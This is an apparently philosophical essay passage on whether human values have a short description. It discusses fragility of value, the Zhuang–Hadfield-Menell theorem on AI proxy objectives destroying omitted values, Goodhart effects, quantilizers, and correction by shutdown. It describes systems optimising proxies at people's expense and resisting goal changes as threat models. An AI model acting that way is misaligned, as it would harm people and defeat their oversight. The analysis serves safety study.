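Someone could accept all of this and still think that compression is good in itself, though less good than many other things. The encrypting device doesn't refute this view, because almost any good thing would lead to bad results if it were a capable system's only goal. In Yudkowsky's talk, a machine that maximises smiles fills galaxies with microscopic smiling faces, but this doesn't show that smiling has no value.

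The device does refute the stronger view that progress is valuable in proportion to the bits saved. On that view, one run of the device would be worth about a thousand times as much as discovering the formula behind a million binary digits of π. Diminishing returns wouldn't fix this, because the run would still be worth more than the discovery as long as value keeps rising with the number of bits saved. A defender has to say that the device's bits are worth less, or worth nothing.

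The example of the foundation that considered deciphering an unread script shows what might justify this. The script and the encrypted stream could have the same description lengths, before and after somebody found the key. The trustees would still fund the script, because people wrote it and had something to say. Cracking the cipher by ingenuity might also deserve some admiration, but the agent only reads the key off a display, and the formula gives the same reward either way.

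So the more modest view seems right if it is about understanding something worth understanding, with compression as a sign that the understanding is real. The New Atlantis report makes the related argument that even if fractals help explain why people like Jackson Pollock's paintings, viewers are moved by the paintings and not by the simple equations behind them.

### Works that set their own pace

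Looks's second amendment concerns how people value delayed rewards. In standard theory, an agent discounts future rewards exponentially, so a reward r that is t units of time away is worth rγ^t, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Looks cites evidence that humans and many animals instead discount hyperbolically, so the same reward is worth roughly r/(1 + t).

| Discounting | 6 today | 10 tomorrow | 6 in ten days | 10 in eleven days |
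|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0049 |
| Hyperbolic | 6 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The exponential discounter prefers the smaller reward in both cases. The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the larger reward when both are far off, but takes the smaller one once it is available.

Schmidhuber holds that a person viewing a complex painting should shift their attention in the order that yields the most new compressibility they can learn quickly. But according to Looks, a hyperbolic discounter can't keep to such a plan, because quick rewards from obvious details will keep interrupting it. He suggests that people therefore prefer works that control the pace for them, even if a more patient observer could get more out of something else. A concert does this better than a detective novel, because the audience can't skip to the finale, while a reader can always turn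 to the last page.

Looks offers no experiment to support this. Tam and Inzlicht found that students were more bored when they could skip through a video, which fits his suggestion, but they did not find the corresponding effect of switching between videos in their older and more varied sample. Unlike the weights, pacing is a matter of structure, so a formal criterion could include it by scoring the order in which a work reveals its regularities. Looks advises designers of AI systems to bear pacing in mind, but they may have little reason to copy it, since an agent that discounted exponentially could keep to its plan for the painting without help from the painter.

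## What happens to the values a measure leaves out

An agent that earned its compression progress from encrypting devices could get rid of friendship or clean air without disliking them, just because it wanted the land and electricity for something else. Yudkowsky extends this worry to every goal that leaves out part of what humans value. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a system with detailed human values shapes it.

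Yudkowsky's evidence is imagined minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the right feelings but doesn't care what they are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind doesn't value conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

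Some of the formal criteria would keep only novelty. A system that followed them would leave out far more of what humans value than any of these minds does. The future it created might be full of new things but contain no one who matters.

Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could never understand. But he argues that such a galaxy would come about only if something that wanted it was in control.

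*Complexity of value*, a page on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, compares leaving out one value to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent like the friend. The comparison explains the thesis well but doesn't support it, because one wrong digit makes the call fail completely, whereas other things can survive an omission. A cake, for example, needs flour but not vanilla. Yudkowsky himself says that only some omissions would destroy everything, so the argument depends on which human values those are.

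### Ten units and two values

A small example shows what the argument requires. Suppose people value novelty (n) and companionship (c) and divide ten units of resources between the two, starting with 2 for novelty and 8 for companionship. A system whose goal mentions only novelty then gradually moves resources from companionship to novelty until companionship has none. The table gives the true value of the result under three assumptions about how the two values combine.

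| Novelty, companionship | √n + √c | ln n + ln c | n + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 | 10 |
| 5, 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 10 |
| 8, 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 | 10 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 | 10 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 | minus infinity | 10 |

The system does the same thing in every column. With square roots, people gain until the split is even, return to where they started when it reaches 8 and 2, and end up about a quarter worse off. With logarithms, they lose everything. A plain sum shows no loss, because a unit of novelty makes up for a unit of companionship.

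Yudkowsky's conclusion needs three premises, and the example shows what happens without each. One is strong optimisation. If the system had stopped at an even split, the result would have been an improvement whether measured with square roots or logarithms, even though the system's goal did not include companionship.

Another premise is that the values compete for resources. If the system could raise novelty from 2 to 10 without reducing the 8 units of companionship, the sum of square roots would rise to 5.99. Growth can also make up for a neglected value when square roots are used. If a system increased the total from 10 units to 100 and put them all into novelty, the sum of square roots would be 10, more than twice its starting value, though the sum of logarithms would still be minus infinity. Competition is more likely when the system's goal has no natural limit. AI Impacts' *argument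 for ai x risk from variance in human values* quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who points out that anyone who wants things to go a certain way has a reason to control whatever gives them leverage over the outcome.

The argument depends most on its remaining premise, that the values can't replace one another. Suppose people have 100 equally important values instead of two, and a system ignores one and divides resources evenly among the rest. If total value is the sum of the square roots, they lose only about 0.5% of the possible value. If it is the sum of the logarithms, they still lose everything. So the claim that a single omission can ruin the future requires both that people value many things and that at least some of those things combine like the logarithms.

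(The minus infinity itself means less than it seems to. Multiplying n by c ranks all the splits in the same order as adding the logarithms, and gives 0 at the end instead. The two differ over gambles. With logarithms, no prize could justify the smallest risk of losing all companionship, whereas with the product a large enough prize could.)

Conscious experience is the best candidate for a value that works like this, because it is hard to see what discoveries are worth if nobody is aware of anything. Boredom is a weaker candidate, because someone could think that one superb experience repeated forever is a terrible waste but still better than an empty universe. That would make the loss more like the one in the square-root column.

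### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this kind of example. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot receives a goal that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The model makes the following assumptions.

- The human's utility, U, rises with every attribute.
- Every attribute uses up resources, so once the limit is reached, increasing one means decreasing another.
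- The robot's goal, which they call the proxy utility, rises with every attribute that it mentions and ignores the others.
- The robot changes the world gradually and eventually makes the proxy utility as high as it can go.
- The human can change the world only through the robot.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers include only those two in the goal.

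Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1. Designers who checked their results early would see the metric and the true value rising together.

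Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal, so the state would not be final. They note that this needn't be bad in itself, because the minimum may be perfectly tolerable.

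Their main theorem determines when the result is as bad as one likes. It concerns the set of states that are feasible and give the human at least some level of utility u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

Here s is a state of the world, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that s is within the resource limit. The condition is that this set must be compact for every u, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, maximising any such incomplete proxy with any algorithm pushes the human's utility to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

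The logarithmic version of the two-value example meets the condition if companionship is measured on a logarithmic scale, on which it can fall without limit. For example, if companionship can drop below about a tenth of a unit, total value ends up below zero. The plain sum n + c fails the condition because people could keep trading one value for the other and still have a total of 10. In the square-root version, the omitted value, companionship, falls to its minimum as predicted, but total value falls no further than 3.16 because companionship can't go below zero.

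Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to recognise. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase, divided by the resources it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The theorem's condition holds if the sensitivity of each attribute never rises and eventually falls to zero as people get more of it, the attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost, and the cost of adding more of any attribute never gets close to zero. Diminishing returns are common, so this covers many ordinary cases.

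The assumption about resources is easier to question. Many good things help to produce one another, and if people get most of their new ideas from talking to friends, a system that maximised novelty would have a reason to protect friendship. Yudkowsky could reply that it would do so only until it found a more efficient source of new ideas. That seems right for a very capable system, but a weaker one might never find one. Another assumption in the model is that the omitted attributes have no weight at all in the goal. That is natural for a short formula but less so for a goal that a machine has learned from people.

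### Holding still and checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. The simpler is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that its proxy goal doesn't mention. If the proxy correctly values the attributes it does mention, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But in the two-value example all ten units are in use, so a system that had to leave companionship at 8 could do nothing. The system would also need to know which attributes to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that protecting a large and unknown set of them is difficult.

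The other remedy is to let the human change the goal or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee that the human benefits, because a robot could destroy a lot of companionship for a tiny gain in novelty before anyone intervened. In the worst case, the human's best choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices omitted attributes only when the resources go into the attributes in its goal. They prove that if the goal consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough changes make the human better off.

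Suppose value is the sum of the square roots of novelty and companionship, and people start with 2 units of novelty and 8 of companionship. Another unit of novelty is then worth about twice as much as another unit of companionship, so people should begin by asking for novelty. They should stop at 5 and 5, where another unit of either is worth the same, and they will if they check after every unit. If the system moves six units between checks, they end up with 8 and 2, which is no better than where they started. If it moves eight, they lose all companionship before they can respond. The guarantee thus depends on how fast the system works compared with how fast people respond, and on the system not interfering with their ability to change its goal.

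Combining the remedies works even better. At each step, people put the most and the least sensitive attributes into the goal and hold the others fixed. In the recommendation example, they could first have the system trade diversity for revenue, which takes both to 5, and then trade well-being for engagement, which takes those to 5 as well. The total reaches 20, the highest possible, and no goal includes more than two of the four attributes.

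This result is encouraging for simple formulas, because a series of incomplete goals can do what no single one could. However, people must know at each step which attributes matter most and least, including those that are hard to measure. In the example, these include the community's well-being, which the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. So even if each formula is short, the people who keep replacing it have to account for the values it leaves out.

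### When a proxy survives hard optimisation

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once people start optimising it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes one way this can happen. They cite a 2018 paper in which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.

The mechanism closest to the fragility argument is extremal Goodhart, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *An even deeper atheism*. A proxy may be correlated with true value among familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the correlation breaks down. A top score on the proxy then gives no information about true value, so we should expect the winning option to be about as good as a random one. Carlsmith adds that a proper argument would have to explain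 when and why the correlation breaks down.

Imprecision alone does little harm. Suppose a proxy differs from true value by at most ε for every option the system can reach. The option with the highest proxy score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. This holds however hard the system searches. In the square-root example, a proxy accurate to within 0.1 would lead to a true value of at least 4.27, which is better than the starting point.

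The danger comes from options that the proxy gets badly wrong. How much these matter depends on how common and how large the errors are. Suppose every option has a true value and a measurement error, both following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is their sum. If a system examines 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest proxy score, that option's true value will be about 2.3 on average. If it examines ten million, the average rises to about 3.7. The proxy overstates the chosen option's true value in both cases, but the larger search still finds a better option on average.

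Now suppose that one option in a million contains a fault that adds between 1,000 and 2,000 points to the proxy and nothing to true value. A search of 1,000 options will rarely find one, so the true value of the chosen option is still about 2.3 on average. A search of ten million will find about ten, and the system will choose the one with the largest fault. Its true value will be about 0 on average, no better than an option picked at random, as extremal Goodhart predicts. The encrypting device is a fault of this kind for a capable agent that maximises compression progress.

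An ordinary option may be acceptable if the system is choosing a film for the evening, but not if it is choosing among all possible arrangements of matter, since nearly all of those contain nothing anyone would care about. Testing the system on 1,000 options also gives almost no warning of how it will behave on ten million.

### How wrong the values would be

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists what she sees as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. She objects to the fragility argument because Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of value, which is a very particular way of being slightly wrong, and she doubts that such errors are likely. She compares values to faces. Someone describing a face in writing may forget to mention nostrils, but a machine learning system trained on pictures of faces is unlikely to leave them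 out. A system that learned human values in a similar way might get the proportions wrong and still include everything important.

The two-value example partly supports her. Suppose the true value is √n + √c, but the system gives novelty a weight of w and companionship 1 − w. The table shows the outcome when the system's goal has the right shape, w√n + (1 − w)√c, and when it simply adds the weighted amounts, wn + (1 − w)c.

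| Weight on novelty | Result with square roots | True value | Result with plain amounts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.9, 3.1 | 4.39 | 10, 0 | 3.16 |
| 2/3 | 8, 2 | 4.24 | 10, 0 | 3.16 |
| 0.9 | 9.9, 0.1 | 3.49 | 10, 0 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 10, 0 | 3.16 | 10, 0 | 3.16 |

Including a value in the goal protects it only if the goal also reflects the way people want a thing less as they get more of it. With a goal like that, the system can give novelty nearly twice the weight of companionship and still leave people better off than when they started. Mixed objectives of this sort are therefore much safer than a single formula. But if the goal counts only plain amounts, any weight on novelty above one half sends all the resources there, so a goal that is 51 per cent novelty and 49 per cent companionship has the same result as one that omits companionship. Neither version protects a third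 value that nobody thought to include.

This also helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Grace disagree. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, its value would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for random changes to code, since deleting one square-root sign can turn the left half of the table into the right half. Grace is thinking of changes that are small by human standards, such as making the nose on a face slightly longer. Two goals can be similar in code but very different by human standards, or the reverse, and neither writer has shown which kind of error a real system would make.

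Grace's comparison also fits imitation better than maximisation. An image generator produces typical faces, but when researchers search for the picture that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise and strange patterns. Similarly, a system that had learned human values might do well if it tried to produce typical good outcomes, but if it searched for the highest-scoring outcome, it might find one that scores well without being good.

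In an earlier essay, Grace argued that even a goal with serious errors need not be fatal if AI systems gain influence gradually. The outcome then depends on how fast the systems push the world in a bad direction compared with how fast people can correct them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for regular checks depends on the same comparison. Neither argument applies if a system becomes powerful too quickly for anyone to correct it, which is the situation Yudkowsky mainly has in mind.

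### Optimising less

If strong optimisation causes the damage, designers could build systems that optimise less. One such system, a quantilizer, picks at random from the top-scoring few per cent of an ordinary range of actions. In the two-value example, if people habitually devote between 1 and 6 units to novelty, spread evenly, a system picking from the top tenth of that range would choose between 5.5 and 6 units. The true value would be about 4.46, almost the best possible. If the range ran from 0 to 10 instead, the system would choose between 9 and 10 units and leave people worse off than when they started. The method therefore relies on habits that already reflect the value of companionship, and it helps less in situations where people have no habits.

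Designers could also give the system a goal that it can fully satisfy, such as reaching 5 units of novelty. It would then stop at the even split. But somebody has to choose that number, and the right choice depends on how much companionship is worth. A system that could never be completely certain it had reached its target might also keep using resources to check.

Limiting how hard one system optimises also leaves other systems free to optimise harder. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky and those who share his outlook generally expect some agent to drive the future very hard in its favoured direction, unless civilisation collapses or people coordinate to prevent it. If they are right, limited optimisation protects people only when everyone who can build a powerful system adopts it. The fragility argument also uses this expectation as a premise, so it loses support if the expectation is wrong.

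### Futures run by other people

Carlsmith's main objection is that the argument proves more than its proponents want. Extremal Goodhart applies to any two agents whose values differ slightly, whether or not one is a machine, and people's values differ from one another. If a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future, then a future that another person optimised would be worthless too.

Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. Similarly, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But if each group could reshape the universe, classical utilitarians would fill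 it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who observes that charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong under almost every moral system, because people developed all of them to fit the same familiar cases. Taken to extremes, the systems lead to completely different worlds.

One reply is that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also doubts that thinking would remove selfishness. If Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally, they can reason perfectly and still disagree. The argument even applies to a person's own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Taken to its conclusion, it implies that people can trust only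 their present selves.

Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips. The objection is that anyone who agrees with him must reject or qualify one of the steps that led to the conclusion. If the differences between people turn out not to be disastrous, this may also show how much AI systems would have to differ from humans before the result was disastrous.

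In the two-value example, a neighbour who cares about both values but gives novelty twice the weight of companionship would choose 8 units of novelty and 2 of companionship. Measured by the equally weighted square roots, this split is 95 per cent as good as the best one. A neighbour who cared only about novelty would score 71 per cent of the best by the square roots and zero by the product. This suggests that ordinary differences in emphasis are fairly harmless, at least when both goals have the right shape, but that leaving a value out is as dangerous in a person as in a machine.

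The harm an omission does also depends on how power is divided. Suppose one neighbour cares only about novelty and another only about companionship, and each controls five of the ten units. If both optimise as hard as they can, the result is an even split between novelty and companionship, which neither of them wanted. Someone who values both would prefer this split to a future in which either neighbour controlled all ten units, though the preference would be weaker if novelty and companionship are worth much only when the same person has both.

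## Whether human values have a short description

Even if compression progress, symmetry and Birkhoff's ratio all fail as measures of value, some other short formula might succeed. There are more than 10^2400 possible texts of 1,000 bytes, and philosophers have tried very few of them as theories of value. Yudkowsky and others nevertheless expect every short formula to fail. Their thesis, called complexity of value, is that human values have no short description.

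Arbital introduces the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, power, adventure and a good reputation, and it ends with "etc." Many items also lack a short definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. Arbital gives the example of somebody explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI system. The system first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that the system couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

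Arbital also argues that we should expect attempts to compress human values to fail, because most strings can hardly be compressed at all. But this treats human values like a string picked at random. Many things that look complicated, such as the motions of the planets, turned out to have short descriptions, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think that values are different.

### Many drives from one process

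Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains the complexity of human values by how they evolved. Natural selection has a very simple criterion, which is how many copies of itself a gene leaves. But no animal could work out which of its actions would leave the most descendants, so selection produced many separate drives that worked well enough on average, such as hunger, fear of heights, affection for infants, envy and curiosity. People pursue the objects of these drives as ends in themselves. Adoptive parents, for example, don't love a baby less because it carries none of their genes. Nothing in this process would have made these many ends reducible to one rule.

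This argument doesn't imply that human values are endlessly complex. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, so everything people inherit through their genes fits into about 6 billion bits. Most of that information has nothing to do with motivation. Culture and experience add more, but a description of human values could still be much longer than a one-line formula and much shorter than 6 billion bits.

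The LessWrong user Dmytry objected in *Complexity based moral values* that the laws of physics are simple and produced human morality, so morality must arise from simple rules. Another user, cousin_it, answered that physics can contain objects far more complex than its laws. A very short program can print every string of a million bits, but specifying a particular one takes about a million more bits. Dmytry replied that evolution is less wasteful than that. If even one simulated society in a trillion developed principles that we would call moral, singling it out would take only about 40 bits.

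The figure of 40 bits depends on how much the society has to share with ours. General principles of cooperation may be common among social species, because they help in many environments. If human values also include a thousand independent details that could each have gone either way, singling out a society that shares them all would take a thousand bits. Arbital accepts that a tiny program might in principle pick out human values by re-running evolution. It sets this possibility aside because the program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

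### Which drives would survive reflection

In *What's wrong with simplicity of value* (2011), Wei Dai questions whether the evolutionary argument is about values, since it explains why behaviour and apparent preferences are complex. If people's real values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, most apparent values could turn out to be mere behaviour that people would drop after enough thought. For example, a full description of human behaviour would have to include some people's susceptibility to gambling addiction, but few gamblers would call this susceptibility one of their values.

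Dai doesn't claim that human values are simple, only that Yudkowsky's argument isn't enough to show that they are complex.

Cousin_it asked Dai whether he would give up boredom, sympathy for other people, or the desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent. Dai thought he might. When he asked himself why he would mind a future in which people enjoyed the same thing over and over, he found only an aversion to things that are too easy, which he suspected came from wanting to look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He added that "discard" might be the wrong word, because in his view people have to create their values out of their intuitions, so they need a reason to include a value rather than a reason to discard it. But this applies to pleasure as much as to boredom, so someone defending a simple theory also needs a reason to include the one value it keeps.

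Another participant replied that simplicity is rare, so claiming it requires strong evidence. Of all the goals a mind could have, only a few are simple, and human brains are full of accidental detail. Expecting all that detail to reduce to one neat rule is like expecting the air in a room to gather in a corner in a regular grid. Someone objected that large classes of things, including much of mathematics, tend to be simple.

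The dispute depends on the prior, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorems do. If all goals of up to 1,000 bits are equally likely, the chance that a goal has a description of 100 bits or fewer is around one in 2^900. If shorter goals are more likely, the chance may be substantial. The comparison with air is convincing about brains, which we have examined and found complicated, but less convincing about values, because Dai's question is how much of that complication matters.

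I think many readers will prefer the reply that some desires give people a reason to keep them. *What's wrong with simplicity of value* suggests that the desire for varied experiences and the desire to protect loved ones would survive reflection for this reason. A mother deciding whether to stop caring about her children will judge the decision partly by what would happen to them, and so will decide against it.

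The response in the thread was that many beliefs also defend themselves, and that this is a poor reason to hold them. A conspiracy theorist can explain all contrary evidence as part of the conspiracy, but he is wrong because there was no conspiracy, whatever he believes. The mother could be wrong in the same way only if there are facts about what is worth caring about that don't depend on anybody's concerns. If there aren't, it is hard to see what she should consult when she reflects, besides her own concerns.

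Reflection may also rank values without removing any. One contributor approves of reading funny websites, but less than he approves of writing his novel, so he minds the reading only when it takes time from the novel. After reflection he would still value both, so a description of his values would have to include both and specify when each takes priority.

Cousin_it concluded from his exchange with Dai that if reflection lets people change themselves repeatedly, the result will be very sensitive to where they start. He would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his. Dai agreed, and thought that people could diverge just by thinking if they started with different intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions. Someone who feels strongly that morality should be simple might then end up with simple values, while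 someone else might not. In that case, there is no single answer to whether "human values" have a short description.

### What utilitarianism leaves open

Utilitarianism is the obvious candidate for a simple set of values. *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism* (Rosenqvist, 2020) defines the hedonistic version as the view that an act is right if no available alternative would leave a larger surplus of pleasure over pain, and wrong otherwise. This definition fits in one sentence, but a commenter in Dai's thread pointed out that even theories like this have many independent settings, and that changing one can dramatically change which acts count as right.

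For example, in world A, ten computers run exactly the same program, which has a pleasant life worth 10 units. World B contains three different people whose lives are worth 8 units each.

| Rule | World A | World B | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pleasure, counting every copy | 100 | 24 | A |
| Total pleasure, counting identical lives once | 10 | 24 | B |
| Average pleasure | 10 | 8 | A |

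Under all three rules, we should maximise pleasure, but "pleasure" is still undefined in each. The commenter asked whether a program becomes ten times as valuable if it stores a larger number in the register that records its reward. If it doesn't, somebody has to explain what else a program needs. The theory would also have to specify how a complex mind's worth declines as we gradually remove its memory and intelligence.

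Infinite worlds are a further problem for utilitarianism. Suppose a universe contains infinitely many people with lives worth +2 and infinitely many with lives worth −1. If we count them alternately, the running total rises forever. If we count three of the unhappy people for every happy one, it falls forever, even though the people are the same and we never run out of either kind. A utilitarian needs a rule about the order of counting, or a way of comparing worlds that doesn't use totals.

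Replacing pleasure with preferences raises similar questions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) leans toward utilitarianism based on idealised preferences, but leaves open which entities count as agents, how to weigh them against one another, and how to assess the strength of their preferences.

Dai replied that this makes all values complex, and so doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. The reply is correct. A choice between total and average pleasure takes one bit to record, so twenty such choices take twenty bits. A definition of pleasure might take many pages and still be much shorter than a description of everything on Frankena's list.

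The settings matter more for someone who has to find the right theory. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices make about a million versions of utilitarianism, and a person who is 90 per cent sure of each choice has only a 12 per cent chance of being right about all of them. The commenter added that many utilitarians had worked on these issues for 60 years without producing a theory precise enough to program. Dai thought that they had had little reason to try until recently, and that someone with no intuition on a point might reasonably be indifferent to it. That might work for identical copies, which are outside ordinary experience, but not for the definition of pleasure, because the theory can't recommend anything without one.

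### Values that stop mattering at scale

In an earlier essay, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai argues that even if human values are complex, they might favour a simple future. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a far stronger desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of bliss. While it lacks the means to do this, the alien behaves much like a human. If it gained the power to reshape the universe, the result would be rather simple, even though the alien's values are slightly more complex than ours.

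Humans could resemble this alien if only a few of their values can always be satisfied further with more resources. Suppose someone has nine values that are each worth 10 points and need one unit of resources to satisfy completely. A tenth value yields 1 point for every unit, without limit. With 10 units, she does best to satisfy the nine and put the last unit into the tenth, for a total of 91 points. With a million units, the best total is 1,000,081 points, but if she ignored the first nine values she would still get 1,000,000, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent lower.

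Dai suggests that if our values are like this, a system that pursues only the few values that scale could get us almost everything we want. He notes that the argument assumes values are added together. If a value that doesn't scale is instead multiplied by one that does, the system has to pursue both, for the same reason that losing companionship ruined the outcome in some versions of the two-value example.

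The assumption looks doubtful if the nine values include her family's survival and her friendships. By the calculation, losing all nine would lower her score by only 81 points in about a million, so she should accept the loss in exchange for another 100 units of resources. Most people would refuse. A more natural explanation is that their values don't add up in this way, though they could be making an error about large numbers. Dai is unsure which of our values scale and recommends finding out. He also acknowledges that simple values needn't produce a simple outcome.

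### Complexity as the good itself

In *Complexity based moral values*, Dmytry suggests that if people value so many complicated things, they may value complexity itself. He finds happiness attractive when it comes from elaborate experiences passing through elaborate circuits in the brain, and repulsive when it comes from a battery and a wire. He thinks the wire repels him because it is so simple and banal.

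He also applied the idea to the well-known puzzle of whether one person's prolonged torture is worse than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. If we add up the discomfort, enough specks outweigh the torture. But the complexity of a collection grows very slowly when its members are alike, because a description only has to include one member and the number of copies. Even infinitely many specks could therefore be less complex than one person's torture.

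This gives the answer many people want, but the same method would make a second person's torture count for almost nothing if it were just like the first person's. A more basic problem is that complexity is supposed to make torture worse but a happy life better. The measure can't distinguish the two, so someone must already have sorted good experiences from bad ones.

The replies to Dmytry focused on whether people value complexity itself. One reply was that people want you to be happy for specific reasons, which happen not to be simple. They are pleased if you enjoy a painting, but wouldn't care if you were overjoyed because the greatest common divisor of the numbers of red and black cars you saw on the way to work was prime. Dmytry objected that the fact about the cars is much simpler than what the brain does when it looks at a painting. That is true, but the example only stood in for an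 arbitrary and very complicated cause of joy. As the commenter orthonormal explained, nobody can name such a cause briefly, because languages have short names only for the complex things that people care about.

Another reply compared complexity in morality with consistency in belief. If all your beliefs are true, they will be consistent, but making them consistent won't make them true, since you may change a true belief to fit a false one. Similarly, the things people value may all be complex without complexity being a good thing to aim for.

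A maximiser would also produce noise. Dmytry agreed that taking the measure literally would mean heating you to the highest attainable temperature or throwing you into a black hole. He wanted a measure that gives low scores to both regular patterns and noise, and suggested that the mathematics for it might not exist yet. Even with that mathematics, the objection about the cars would still apply.

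### One good or several

Philosophers have long debated the related question of whether only one kind of thing is good in itself, as monists hold, or several kinds are, as pluralists hold. Hedonists are monists, and so was Nozick when he identified value with organic unity. Hurka is a pluralist.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross set out the best-known pluralist theory in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He thought four things are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to what people deserve. He also listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs, showing gratitude and not harming others. These duties can conflict, and Ross believed that no general rule settles which comes first.

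Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001. If producing good were all that mattered, the extra unit would be enough reason to break the promise. Ross thought it obviously wasn't, though a much larger benefit might be. To support his fourth good, he imagined two worlds with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. The virtuous are happy in the first world, and the vicious are happy in the second. If the first world is better, something besides those totals must matter.

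Later pluralists have added an argument from regret. Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), asks why people regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. Someone who takes a £20 note over a £10 note has nothing to regret. But a woman who turns down a job abroad to look after her father may be sure she was right and still feel the loss, which suggests that what she gained was a different kind of good from what she gave up. A monist can answer that she regrets missing particular pleasures, and that equally large ones don't replace them in her feelings. This answer seems fair, so regret is weaker evidence for pluralism than Ross's cases.

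Monists argue that their opponents can't explain how people make decisions. Henry Sidgwick pointed out in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the rules of ordinary morality are vague and conflict with one another, and that people often settle the conflicts by asking what would make everyone happiest. A stronger version of the argument holds that morality must always tell us what to do, which it can do only if everything is measured on one scale. *In Defense of Radical Value Pluralism*, an essay on a personal blog, rejects both claims, arguing that some moral dilemmas may have no right answer and that people may be able to weigh several goods against each other even if the goods are different in kind.

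The same essay quotes the writer Richard Carrier, who thinks the desire for happiness is the only core value and that all other values follow from it and other facts. A good test of such claims, from Arbital, is to imagine the best possible way to produce happiness. A little more freedom usually makes a person a little happier, but the best way to produce happiness may not involve freedom at all, and could be a large number of brains held at maximum bliss. Anyone who would miss freedom in that case values it for more than the happiness it brings.

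Monism isn't the same as having a short description, however, as the following combinations show.

| | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|
| One good | Organic unity, if somebody could define it briefly | Pleasure, if recognising it takes volumes of neuroscience |
| Several goods | Four goods with brief definitions and fixed weights | Everything on Frankena's list, with conditions for each item |

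Ross's theory could have fitted on a page if he had given his goods brief definitions and numerical weights. Its complexity is in what he left to judgement. Pluralism therefore doesn't imply that value is complex. Nor does monism by itself provide a short description of value, since a monist may be unable to define the one good.

### Whether simplicity is evidence in ethics

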